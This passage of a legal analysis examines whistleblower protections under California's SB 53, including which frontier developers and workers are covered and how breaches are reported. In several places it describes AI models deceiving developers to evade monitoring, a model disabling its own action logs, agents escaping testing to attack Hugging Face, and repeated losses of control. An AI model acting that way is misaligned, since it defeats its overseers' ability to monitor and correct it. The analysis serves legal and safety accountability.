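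Gandhi's account is valuable because he took part in the process, but he was also defending a compromise his organization had accepted. He gave no evidence that employees outside safety teams were more likely to abuse the protections. The argument is also weaker than it sounds, because every version of the clause required reasonable cause for a protected disclosure, and no version protected reports to the press. A company worried about its secrets would mostly have had to worry about disclosure to government officials and its own managers.

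Anthropic's role is less clear. Erik Mebust, Wiener's spokesman, told the Public Press that the company had provided "technical assistance" and later publicly supported the bill. Anthropic had also hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, Niemela Pappas & Associates. In its letter of support, which the committee printed in September, Anthropic praised "clear whistleblower protections" for reports of violations and of substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. Anthropic therefore endorsed the narrowed clause, but this evidence doesn't show that it asked for the narrowing, since "technical assistance" could mean anything from correcting a definition to proposing one.

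### Wiener's answers and the missing records

Wiener's staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet before the final vote. The Public Press also cites a July Politico report that he had written to several AI companies, shortly after the governor's experts published their findings, asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill". Just after the bill passed, Wiener was asked about the late amendments and said he could not recall the details of the end-of-session rush. When the newspaper asked for the names of the people and organizations involved, a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer these questions".

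The Public Press then requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee released an archive of letters sent to other committees, in which opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions. It withheld any direct communications with Wiener and his staff, citing an exemption that permits but does not require the Legislature to keep such records private.

The industry objected to protecting contractors, who were then removed from the bill, and the Assembly's analysts attributed the removal to the opposition's concerns. Gandhi's account and the July letter suggest that the same pressure produced the "covered employee" definition, but this is only an inference. Nobody has publicly identified who drafted the new wording. Wiener also had his own reason to compromise, since Newsom had vetoed his previous bill after heavy industry lobbying. The rule about publicly available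 information may have come partly from the working group, which had urged legislators to focus on risks beyond those already posed by tools such as search engines.

At a press event on 10 November, the Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protected employees who reported a safety concern before any harm occurred. "I think it would be before or after," he answered. The newspaper treated this as largely mistaken, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or other harm to have already occurred. Wiener's answer was vague, but it was closer to the text than the newspaper's reading. The list of incidents determines who is a covered employee and which incidents a company must report. Employees may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which can exist before anyone is hurt.

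Wiener also said the law was the first he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that were legal. The Public Press found that federal aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws already protected such reports, from contractors as well as employees.

Some early supporters regretted the result. Margaux Ewen, who directs the whistleblower program at the nonprofit The Signals Network, called the narrower definition "concerning" in an industry with so little regulation. She argued that the broadest possible definition would best protect whistleblowers and the people affected by the technology. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had backed the bill in the spring partly because of its broad whistleblower provisions, said her group had wanted them to be "fairly broad and fairly standard", but that the Legislature had narrowed them to certain people in certain parts of a company and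 to threats of catastrophic loss. At the November event, Wiener said he had no plans to update the law.

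## Which developers are bound and which workers are protected

Section 1107.1 protects a worker only if her employer is a *frontier developer* and her own job makes her a *covered employee*. The employer can contest either point when she sues. Whether a company is a frontier developer depends mostly on how much computing power it has used, which outsiders can only estimate. One loosely worded sentence defines which workers are covered employees.

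### The computing test

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person, in practice a company, that has trained or begun to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 sets no minimum cost, whereas SB 1047 also required that training cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, the ban on retaliation will therefore cover less wealthy companies.

A company qualifies as soon as it starts a training run for which it intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations. An engineer who sees something alarming early in the run need not wait for the total to pass that threshold before reporting it. The company might reply that it never planned so large a run, but its budget and hardware bookings would usually show whether it had.

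The total also includes computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training that rewards a model for good outputs) and other material changes, so a model that starts just under the threshold can cross it months later. According to JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53*, a developer that has qualified because of one model keeps its duties for that model even if the developer later uses less computing power. The statute's phrase "has trained" supports that reading.

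The act is less clear about companies that fine-tune another company's model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written shortly before the Legislature's final vote, argued that a large bank or retailer could license a frontier model, customize it and have no obligations under the act. A reader objected that the computing total includes the original training run, so the bank's version would exceed the threshold from the start. The reader is probably right that the customized version is a frontier model, but a frontier *developer* must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, and the bank would have used only a little. The newsletter's reading therefore fits the text better. SB 1047 had a separate, lower threshold for companies that fine-tuned covered models, and SB 53 has none. Employees of a company that only adapts other companies' models therefore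 probably have no rights under section 1107.1, even if the adapted model is dangerous.

### The revenue test

A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. Revenue unrelated to AI also counts. A developer whose combined revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large in January 2027.

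*Out of Control* criticized the revenue test on the ground that a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". It also noted that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, though the act affects only those that also meet the computing test. The criticism applies less to the whistleblower provisions than to the rest of the act, because only one of them, the anonymous internal channel, depends on revenue.

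### Which companies meet the tests

The act does not require a company to announce that it is a frontier developer or to publish how much computing power it has used. The transparency report that must accompany a new frontier model includes its release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not the amount of computing power used to train it, so outsiders have to estimate that.

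Estimates of how many developers the law covers differ. On 26 January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three models over the threshold, from developers "like OpenAI and xAI". It also lists fines of up to $10 million and a power for the Attorney General to change the definitions. The enacted law contains neither, so the Centre seems to have worked partly from an earlier draft. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, but also claims that no current model meets the threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

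The second Brookings claim cannot be right if the figures in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* are even roughly correct. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about a fifth of the threshold. Its highest estimates for five leading developers, from around the middle of 2025, were these:

| Developer | Model | Estimated training operations |
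|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 (model still in training) |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 (no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro) |

Only the xAI figure is well above the threshold. Epoch estimated that Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is below the threshold, which seems to conflict with the Institute's decision to count OpenAI. But Epoch inferred many of its totals from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its GPT-4.5 estimate is too low by that factor, the actual total is about 1.4 × 10^26. The Institute may also have had a later OpenAI model in mind.

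All of these companies have trained newer models since, and their conduct gives some further evidence that they are frontier developers under the California act. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices align with the act and with the European Union's code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This evidence is only suggestive, because the European rules start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold, so a company could need a framework under them without being a frontier developer in California. Having a published policy is weaker evidence still. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve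 companies that have one, including Cohere, Naver and Magic, and some of them published theirs voluntarily before the act existed.

As of late 2026, the act probably binds at least those five developers. The evidence on computing power is strongest for xAI, while the cases for Google and Meta rely more on inference. All five are probably large developers. The Institute left xAI off its list of large developers, but the revenue of any company under common control with xAI also counts, and Elon Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA have published safety policies and could afford training runs of this size, but that does not show that they have started one.

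The list will probably grow, since one analysis cited by JD Supra projected about 30 models over the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California must still make to implement it.

The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the act will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes, which would need a new law. Because the Labor Code borrows both developer definitions from the transparency chapter, changing them there would also change who has whistleblower protection. If the Legislature raised the threshold to keep pace with the frontier, employees of companies left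 below it could lose these protections even though their employers' models had become no safer.

### Covered employees and critical safety incidents

Under section 1107 of the Labor Code, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.
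2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a foundation model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A foundation model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The transparency chapter has its own list of incidents that a company must report to the state. The September amendment limited the theft of weights in that list to cases of death or bodily injury. The Labor Code's list also covers thefts that cause a loss of property, which widens the class of protected employees. A thief could use a stolen model to break into banks or extort businesses without injuring anyone. A security engineer who guards the weights can therefore say that her job is to prevent a loss of property, and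 she does not have to show that a theft might physically hurt somebody.

The lists also cover different models. The transparency chapter's incidents involve frontier models, while the Labor Code's involve foundation models of any size. Someone who tests a model at OpenAI can be a covered employee even if that model took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

It is unclear whether the theft of weights is itself a loss of property. If it is, almost every theft would qualify, and so would everyone who works to prevent theft. The transparency chapter defines property to include intangible things, but the Labor Code chapter does not repeat that definition. A company would argue that the words "results in" require some further loss and that copying a file does not take it away from its owner. Both chapters exclude a fall in the value of equity, so a drop in the developer's share price after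 a theft would not count.

An employee can be covered before any incident happens, because the definition refers to responsibility for the *risk* of one. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that concerns should not have to result in "these dramatic occurrences" before an employee may report them. She confuses who may report with what they may report, and she lists only the first three kinds of incident. The fourth requires no injury or loss, and it extends coverage to staff whose job is to detect models that evade monitoring.

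### The broad reading and the narrow one

According to the Institute for Law & AI, a broad reading of the class of protected employees could include a substantial share of a company's staff, such as anyone with any responsibility for information security. A narrow reading could include only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. The Institute thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but that courts may have to decide.

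The text gives the broad reading a good deal of support. An employee qualifies if she does any one of assessing, managing, or addressing the risk, and the definition does not require this to be her main duty. Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Section 1107.1 also protects reports to "another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover, or correct" the problem, so the drafters expected some covered employees to lack that authority, which suggests that the group extends below the people in charge of safety. The industry coalition had warned in July 2025 that a limit of this kind might cover everyone who tested a model.

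An employer would first argue that the words "responsible for" limit who is covered, because many people's work affects a risk but a company makes far fewer of them responsible for it. The Legislature also replaced a clause that protected all employees with one that protected only some, and section 1107.1 expressly mentions "employees who are not covered employees". The employer would argue that a court therefore cannot use liberal construction to extend the protection to the whole workforce. It could add that critical safety incidents are rare and severe, so an employee who deals with spam accounts or offensive outputs does not work on the risk of such incidents.

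A court could sensibly take a middle position and ask whether the employee's actual duties involve any of the four risks, whatever her team is called. This test would follow the words "responsible for" while preventing a company from shrinking the group of protected employees by renaming its safety team or leaving it with three members. It would still require evidence about each person's work.

In practice, the employer first decides which of its staff it considers covered. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written for companies' chief lawyers, advises them to identify covered employees and send them notices of their rights. The resulting list has no legal force, since the statute defines covered employees by their responsibilities. But a signed notice is good evidence that the company regarded an employee as covered, and an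 employee without one may assume, perhaps wrongly, that she has no protection.

### Employees in doubtful positions

Outside safety teams, a security engineer who controls access to model weights has the strongest claim to protection, because her job is to prevent the first kind of incident. It is less clear whether an engineer who maintains the office network is protected. An attacker might reach the weights through that network, and the Institute's broad reading would probably include her, but a court might want proof that protecting the weights was part of her work.

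A researcher who runs training jobs and happens to discover a danger has weaker protection. Suppose she notices that a model has been switching off the logs that record its actions. Her job is to make the model more capable, and nobody has asked her to assess its risks, so her first report, which matters most, is the least likely to be protected. If her manager then tells her to look into the problem, she becomes responsible for addressing the risk, and the section should protect what she reports from then on.

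An employee whose coverage is unclear might find help in the company's documents. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If the framework or an internal policy requires all technical staff to watch for signs of deception and escalate them, she can argue that the company has made her responsible for that risk. If it assigns the task to a named team, the company has a stronger argument that she is not responsible. Even if she falls outside the protected class, she keeps the protection that every employee has for reporting a breach of law.

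Policy work divides in a similar way. An officer who drafts the rules for halting a dangerous training run is clearly managing risk, while a lobbyist for the same company is not. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the Right to Warn signatories, falls somewhere between. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes him as a former governance researcher at OpenAI who went public with allegations that he had witnessed a breach of internal safety protocols. He told the outlet's partner CalMatters that SB 1047's whistleblower protections were among his reasons for supporting the bill. Under SB 53, a governance researcher who studies how a model might cause a catastrophe can argue that he assesses the risk, but his employer can respond that he studied it as a general question and that nobody relied on him to judge any particular model.

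### Contractors and agency staff

Section 1107.1 protects employees without defining the term. The Legislature removed contractors from the bill, but someone a company calls a contractor may still legally be an employee. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think a good lawyer could argue that the act covers certain contractors. Ganz works at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders.

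Such a lawyer would begin with section 2775 of the Labor Code and its "ABC test". The test treats a person who provides labor or services for pay as an employee unless the hiring company proves three things:

- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact;
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
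- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

The company must prove all three parts of the ABC test, so failing one makes the worker an employee. If a contractor has spent two years testing models full-time for a single developer, on its systems and under its managers, the developer would probably fail A and C. B would also be hard to prove, since testing its own models is a normal part of an AI developer's business. As an employee, she would almost certainly be a covered employee, because her whole job is to assess risk.

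Part B of the ABC test could make even a freelance red-teamer with several clients an employee. She controls her own methods and runs a real business, but red-teaming may still be part of the developer's usual course of business. Her status might then depend on the Labor Code's exemptions from the test, which cover some professional services and some contracts between businesses. For most exempt work, courts apply the older test from the California Supreme Court's 1989 *Borello* decision, which gives most weight to the company's right to control how the work is done. The exemption for business contracts has many conditions, including a written contract and the freedom to take other clients, set one's own hours and negotiate one's own rates. A freelancer who meets them all is probably outside section 1107.1.

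Section 2775 covers the whole Labor Code, including section 1107.1, but a company would surely cite *Bennett* on the burden of proof. It would also point out that the Legislature deleted contractors on purpose. However, the deletion removed people who really are contractors and does not address people whom the company has mislabeled.

A staffing agency that sends a red-teamer to an AI company is her employer, but it has trained no model and so is not a frontier developer. When she reports lawbreaking, Section 1102.5 expressly treats the AI company, as the client business, as an employer too. Section 1107.1 has no equivalent clause, so if she reports a danger that breaks no law, she must persuade a court that the AI company was her *joint employer*, meaning that it shared control over her work. Her case would be good if the company's managers set her tasks and could end her assignment, and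 poor if the agency supervised her.

Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that represents employers, notes in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that California defines "employee" and joint employer liability broadly. The firm suggests that developers make sure their service providers and contractors also adopt compliant practices.

### Outside evaluators

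An employee of an independent firm that tests models is much less protected. Her firm is not a frontier developer, and the developer whose models she tests is not her employer unless it controls her work. Without that control, she cannot use section 1107.1 if the developer has her taken off the project for reporting a catastrophic risk. Her firm cannot use the section either if it loses the contract.

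Ganz and Koch think third-party evaluators are best placed to oversee models, being free of the conflicting incentives of the companies' own staff. They point out that a non-disclosure agreement can bar an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator, the public or even the developer's own board. The act's ban on contracts that silence workers protects only covered employees, although other parts of the act rely on evaluators. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its transparency reports must state how far those third parties were involved.

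Evaluators, like any member of the public, may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services (OES). But this channel covers only such incidents, and three types qualify only if harm has already occurred. The act also does not prohibit a developer from punishing an evaluator who makes a report.

### Directors, former employees and workers outside California

The July 2025 text protected unpaid advisors and board members, but the enacted clause does not mention them. A chief scientist who sits on the board is still an employee, but an outside director generally is not. The act requires large developers to share the reports from the anonymous channel with their directors every quarter, yet an outside director who thought the company was ignoring those reports would have no protection under section 1107.1 if she took them to the Attorney General. Unpaid advisors are not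 protected either, and the ABC test does not help them because it applies to people who work for pay.

The act does not mention former employees. The section plainly covers someone whom the company fires for a report she made while working there, since the firing is the retaliation. Its protection is uncertain for someone who resigns, reports a danger a month later, and then faces a lawsuit or the loss of her equity. The definition's present tense ("an employee responsible for") favors the company. But the section forbids a developer to enforce a contract that prevents disclosure, as well as to enter into one, and that ban would do little about exit agreements if it lapsed on an employee's last day. The rule of liberal construction also favors protecting her. According to Luskin, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, expressly covers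 current and former employees and independent contractors.

The definition of a frontier developer has no geographical limit, so a company based in Texas or London can be one. It is less clear which of its workers may sue. The Institute believes the Labor Code governs only people whose employment contract is under California law. A researcher who lives in Oakland and works from home for a company in another state would usually qualify. A researcher in Nevada who works remotely for a San Francisco company has a weaker claim, because California courts generally presume that the state's laws do not apply to conduct elsewhere. She could cite a contract that chooses California law and a dismissal decided by managers in San Francisco. The section mentions remote workers only to require that covered employees who work remotely receive a periodic notice of their rights, and it does not state where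 they must live.

If the act strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body, the contract prevails. The terms of a defense contract might therefore override the rights of an employee working on that project.

### The argument over a narrow class

According to the Institute, limiting the class of protected workers should produce better-informed reports, because the people responsible for critical safety incidents are usually best placed to judge the risks. That would help an official with few AI specialists on staff. The companies' fear for their trade secrets, which helped to narrow the bill, is another reason to limit the class.

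The reasoning has a weakness, because the requirement of reasonable cause already screens out uninformed reports. An accountant who finds a memo in which executives agree to conceal a failed safety test may know more about the danger than most of the safety team. And if expertise were the criterion, outside evaluators would be among the first people to include, but Luskin lists external auditors and consultants among those the definition excludes, along with contractors and other employees.

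The narrow class of protected workers is a bigger problem because its limits are vague. An engineer deciding whether to speak has to predict how a judge would classify her job, and she bears the loss if she guesses wrong. Luskin expects the act's qualifications to make litigation long and expensive, which favors the party with more money. A small class also makes it easier for a company to work out who reported it, a risk the Institute notes with the internal channel.

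The newsletter Out of Control, by contrast, criticized the provisions for protecting people too well. Its author, who admits to not being a labor lawyer, warned that the bill would be a "layoff shield". A covered employee facing dismissal could claim retaliation and ask for an injunction. A court must grant one if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it stays in force during an appeal. The author thought terms such as "loss of control" were so vague that almost anyone could meet this standard, and that companies would pay to settle weak claims. The newsletter suggested requiring evidence linking the dismissal to the report, and a bond or fee-shifting to deter bad-faith claims.

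The act prohibits retaliation *for* a disclosure, so it already requires some evidence of a link between the two. Vague definitions of danger do not help an employee who cannot connect her report to her dismissal. As the Institute points out, employees in any industry who report a breach of law can already seek an injunction, so SB 53 mostly extends an existing remedy to a new kind of report.

The objection is stronger when a company closes a whole safety team. Covered employees write about dangers as part of their job, and a risk assessment sent to a manager can itself be a protected disclosure if the danger is serious enough. Several members of the team might therefore have a plausible claim when they are laid off. The act still lets an employer discipline or dismiss people for *conduct* unrelated to the claim, but it is not clear that a budget cut counts as conduct. This problem comes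 from protecting people whose job is to report dangers. Even the narrowest version of the clause would have to include them, so a wider class would not have created it.

The newsletter also complained that quarterly reports to the board would be a "discovery goldmine", because plaintiffs in unrelated lawsuits could demand them and use them to show that directors knew of a risk. It predicted that companies would respond with careful box-checking, and proposed protecting the reports with legal privilege and sending them to an audit or ethics committee instead of the full board. The written record does burden companies, but it is also part of what makes a report hard to ignore, since a director who has read a warning cannot later claim ignorance of it.

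## Reporting a breach of the act

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports that her employer has broken the transparency chapter. It also protects her if she reports a sufficiently grave danger to the public, even if the danger breaks no law. A breach is usually easier to show, because she can often compare what the company published with what it did. To report a danger, she has to judge how many people a model might hurt.

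### The duties in the transparency chapter

| Duty | Who owes it | A report it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year | Large frontier developers | The framework promises a cyberattack test before each release, and the company skipped it |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | A large developer released a model and left out the results of its bioweapons assessment |
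| Report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it | All frontier developers | Three weeks ago the company found a model deceiving its monitors in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, and it has told nobody |
| Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Thieves have used stolen weights to injure people and are threatening to do it again, and the company is waiting for legal advice |
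| Send OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | An assessment found that an internal coding model could get around its oversight, and the company left it out |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers; for large ones the ban also covers statements about following the framework | An executive told a public hearing that outside experts had tested a model, when none had |

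A large developer writes its own framework. The California Legislature listed ten subjects the framework must address, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it secures unreleased weights, but set no minimum standard for any of them. An employee can therefore report a broken commitment as a breach, but cannot do the same for a commitment that is merely weak. The developer can change its commitments, and it has 30 days to publish a material change with its reasons. An employee who reports a skipped test might learn that the developer had dropped the requirement a week earlier. She would still be protected if she reasonably believed the published version applied.

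The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others for use. A company that uses a model only internally, or shares it mainly so that outsiders can evaluate it, does not have to publish one. Developers may publish the required information in a *system card*, a document that describes a new model and the tests the company ran on it. They may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but must generally describe and justify the redaction, so a disclosed redaction is usually not a breach.

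The 15-day limit for reporting an incident runs from the day the company discovers it, so an employee who complains on the tenth day cannot yet say the report is late. She also cannot look up whether the company has reported, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported, since an employee who reasonably believes that they have not may go to the Attorney General. The statute requires companies to make the 24-hour report to whichever authority suits the incident, which might be the police, although the Institute describes it as another report to OES. A company that has not told OES within a day has therefore not necessarily breached the act.

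Many alarming events do not count as critical safety incidents under the act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the attack fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and in August asked California to extend the act to frontier models still in training or evaluation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI later in 2026 over the attack, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI may not have had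 to report any of those episodes on that ground.

An OpenAI engineer might still have argued that the Hugging Face attack was the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The company could have replied that escaping a test environment is not deception, or that the attack did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If she had reported OpenAI to the Attorney General for not notifying OES, her protection would have depended on whether her reading was reasonable, not whether it was correct.

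The ban on false statements exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still be a breach. The exception does not apply to the other duties, so a developer that sincerely misreads its own framework and skips a safeguard has still failed to comply with the framework.

The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, but employees of smaller ones can also report breaches. If a startup with a frontier model lies about catastrophic risk, it violates the chapter even though the state cannot fine it under the act. The Institute's summary describes the ban on false statements as a duty of large developers alone, which could lead a startup's employee to think she has nothing to report.

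### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying models by danger. The framework requires special safeguards meant to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

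OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that proxy tests and its internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

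Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the relevant autonomy and should have settled any doubt before releasing it. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Whoever is right, the dispute helps show what employees could report. Suppose an OpenAI safety engineer had read the framework as the Midas Project did and told the Attorney General. She would have been alleging a breach of the act, because the act requires the company to follow its framework. OpenAI's admission that the wording was ambiguous would have helped her, because it suggests that a reasonable person could read it either way. But if she had agreed with OpenAI's reading and only thought the safeguards were a good idea, she would have had no breach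 to report.

### How section 1102.5 overlaps with section 1107.1

Section 1102.5 protects an accountant who reports that her company lied about a safety test, because the transparency chapter is a state statute and the lie may violate it. She is probably not a covered employee, so section 1107.1 does not protect her. However, subdivision (j) of that section, as reproduced by FindLaw, expressly preserves the section 1102.5 right for employees who are not covered. A covered employee can rely on both sections.

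Section 1102.5 covers breaches of any law, while the breach ground in section 1107.1 covers only the transparency chapter. The Labor Code, not that chapter, requires the anonymous internal channel, so a covered employee who reports that her company never set one up must rely on section 1102.5. That section also protects an employee whose company punishes her because it expects her to report, and allows reports to a wider range of public bodies.

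The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows why it matters that section 1102.5 covers laws other than SB 53. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its internal policies. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the case the same way. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. An employee who reported the same conduct could have relied on section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed it violated either law, whether or not it also violated SB 53.

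Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation more clearly than section 1107.1 does. Read literally, section 1107.1 forbids a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that retaliates against a covered employee, and a company might argue that a single dismissal is none of these. A court would probably reject that argument, because a later subdivision sets out the burden of proof for a prohibited action "against the covered employee".

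The main advantage of section 1107.1 for a covered employee is that it lacks section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets. The company would find it harder to punish her for attaching test results or model details to her report, though it could argue that the Legislature would have been more explicit if it had meant to let employees share trade secrets.

Section 1107.1 also forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from reporting a breach, while the equivalent ban in section 1102.5 covers only rules, regulations and policies. Section 1107.1 adds little on the burden of proof or injunctions.

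The Institute finds it odd that the breach ground protects only people responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and does not clearly cover everyone responsible for carrying out the transparency chapter. A compliance officer who compiles the summaries for OES may know better than any engineer that one is missing. If she just assembles other people's findings, she may not be a covered employee, and her only protection would then be section 1102.5, which has a trade secret exception.

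### Reasonable cause to believe

Both sections require the employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a breach. The leading guidance is *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*. In 2014, A.C.R., a bartender at an Orange County nightclub, complained to the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. Liu (2023) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that section 1102.5 protected her complaint.

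Section 1102.5 protects employees only if they believe that their information shows a violation (the subjective part of the standard) and that belief is reasonable (the objective part). James Carter would have failed the subjective part because he had not thought that the creatine advice broke any law. A mistaken belief can still be reasonable, and the worker who misread California's equal-pay law kept her protection. Protection for reasonable mistakes matters under SB 53, which is new and does not define terms such as "materially false".

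In the nightclub case, the Court of Appeal had ruled against A.C.R. because the owner already knew he had not paid her. It held that disclosing something means revealing what the recipient does not know, or at least what the employee thinks is new. The Supreme Court rejected that reading. Liu noted that legislators had used "report", "inform" and "complain" interchangeably when they wrote and amended section 1102.5. He added that a wrongdoer is often well placed to correct the wrong, and that several employees who report the same violation can corroborate one another.

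At an AI company, the manager who receives a complaint about a skipped test may be the person who decided to skip it. Under *Kolla's*, an employee who confronts that manager about a breach is still protected, and so is a colleague who repeats the complaint a week later. The ruling interpreted section 1102.5, but courts would probably read "disclosing" the same way in section 1107.1, which the Legislature adopted two years later.

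A lawyer the court appointed to defend the lower court's ruling warned that a broad reading would turn everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. Liu answered that the reasonable cause requirement excludes reports that involve only disagreements about discretionary decisions, policy choices or personal relations. An employer can also win by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

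In AI safety, it is hard to tell a breach from a policy disagreement. An employee who says that the framework's threshold for dangerous biological knowledge is too high disagrees with a policy, but if she says that the company released a model without the required safeguards after it passed the threshold, she is reporting a breach. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI shows how much can depend on the wording. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim, a former engineer, alleges that a co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. He also alleges that he had repeatedly complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. xAI did not immediately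 comment.

xAI could argue that Kim warned of future violations and did not report an existing one. The transparency chapter took effect more than three months after he lost his job, so he could not have reported a breach of it. An engineer in his position today could point to a specific commitment in the company's framework, if it had made one and broken it.

### Worked example: a misstated test result

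Suppose a large frontier developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that gives usable help with making a pathogen in more than 20 percent of test runs. A researcher on the safety team records a rate of 30 percent. The company then releases the model without the safeguards, and its system card gives the rate as 10 percent.

The researcher is a covered employee because her job is to assess catastrophic risk. If her figure is right, the company may have broken three duties by making a false statement about catastrophic risk in the system card, misreporting the results of an assessment, and failing to follow its framework. The error is probably material because it moves the model across the threshold. If the card had said 29 percent, her case would be much weaker.

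The company may have an innocent explanation. The published figure might come from a later version of the model, or the team might have excluded runs in which the test software failed. If so, the statement may be true or may fall within the good-faith exception. The researcher does not have to rule out every innocent explanation before she reports. But if her manager gives her a convincing one and she still reports the company, she may fail the subjective part of the test. If the explanation is weak, or the manager refuses to give one, her belief becomes more reasonable. Her first question to the manager can itself be a protected disclosure if she already has reasonable cause to suspect a breach, even if the manager chose the wrong figure.

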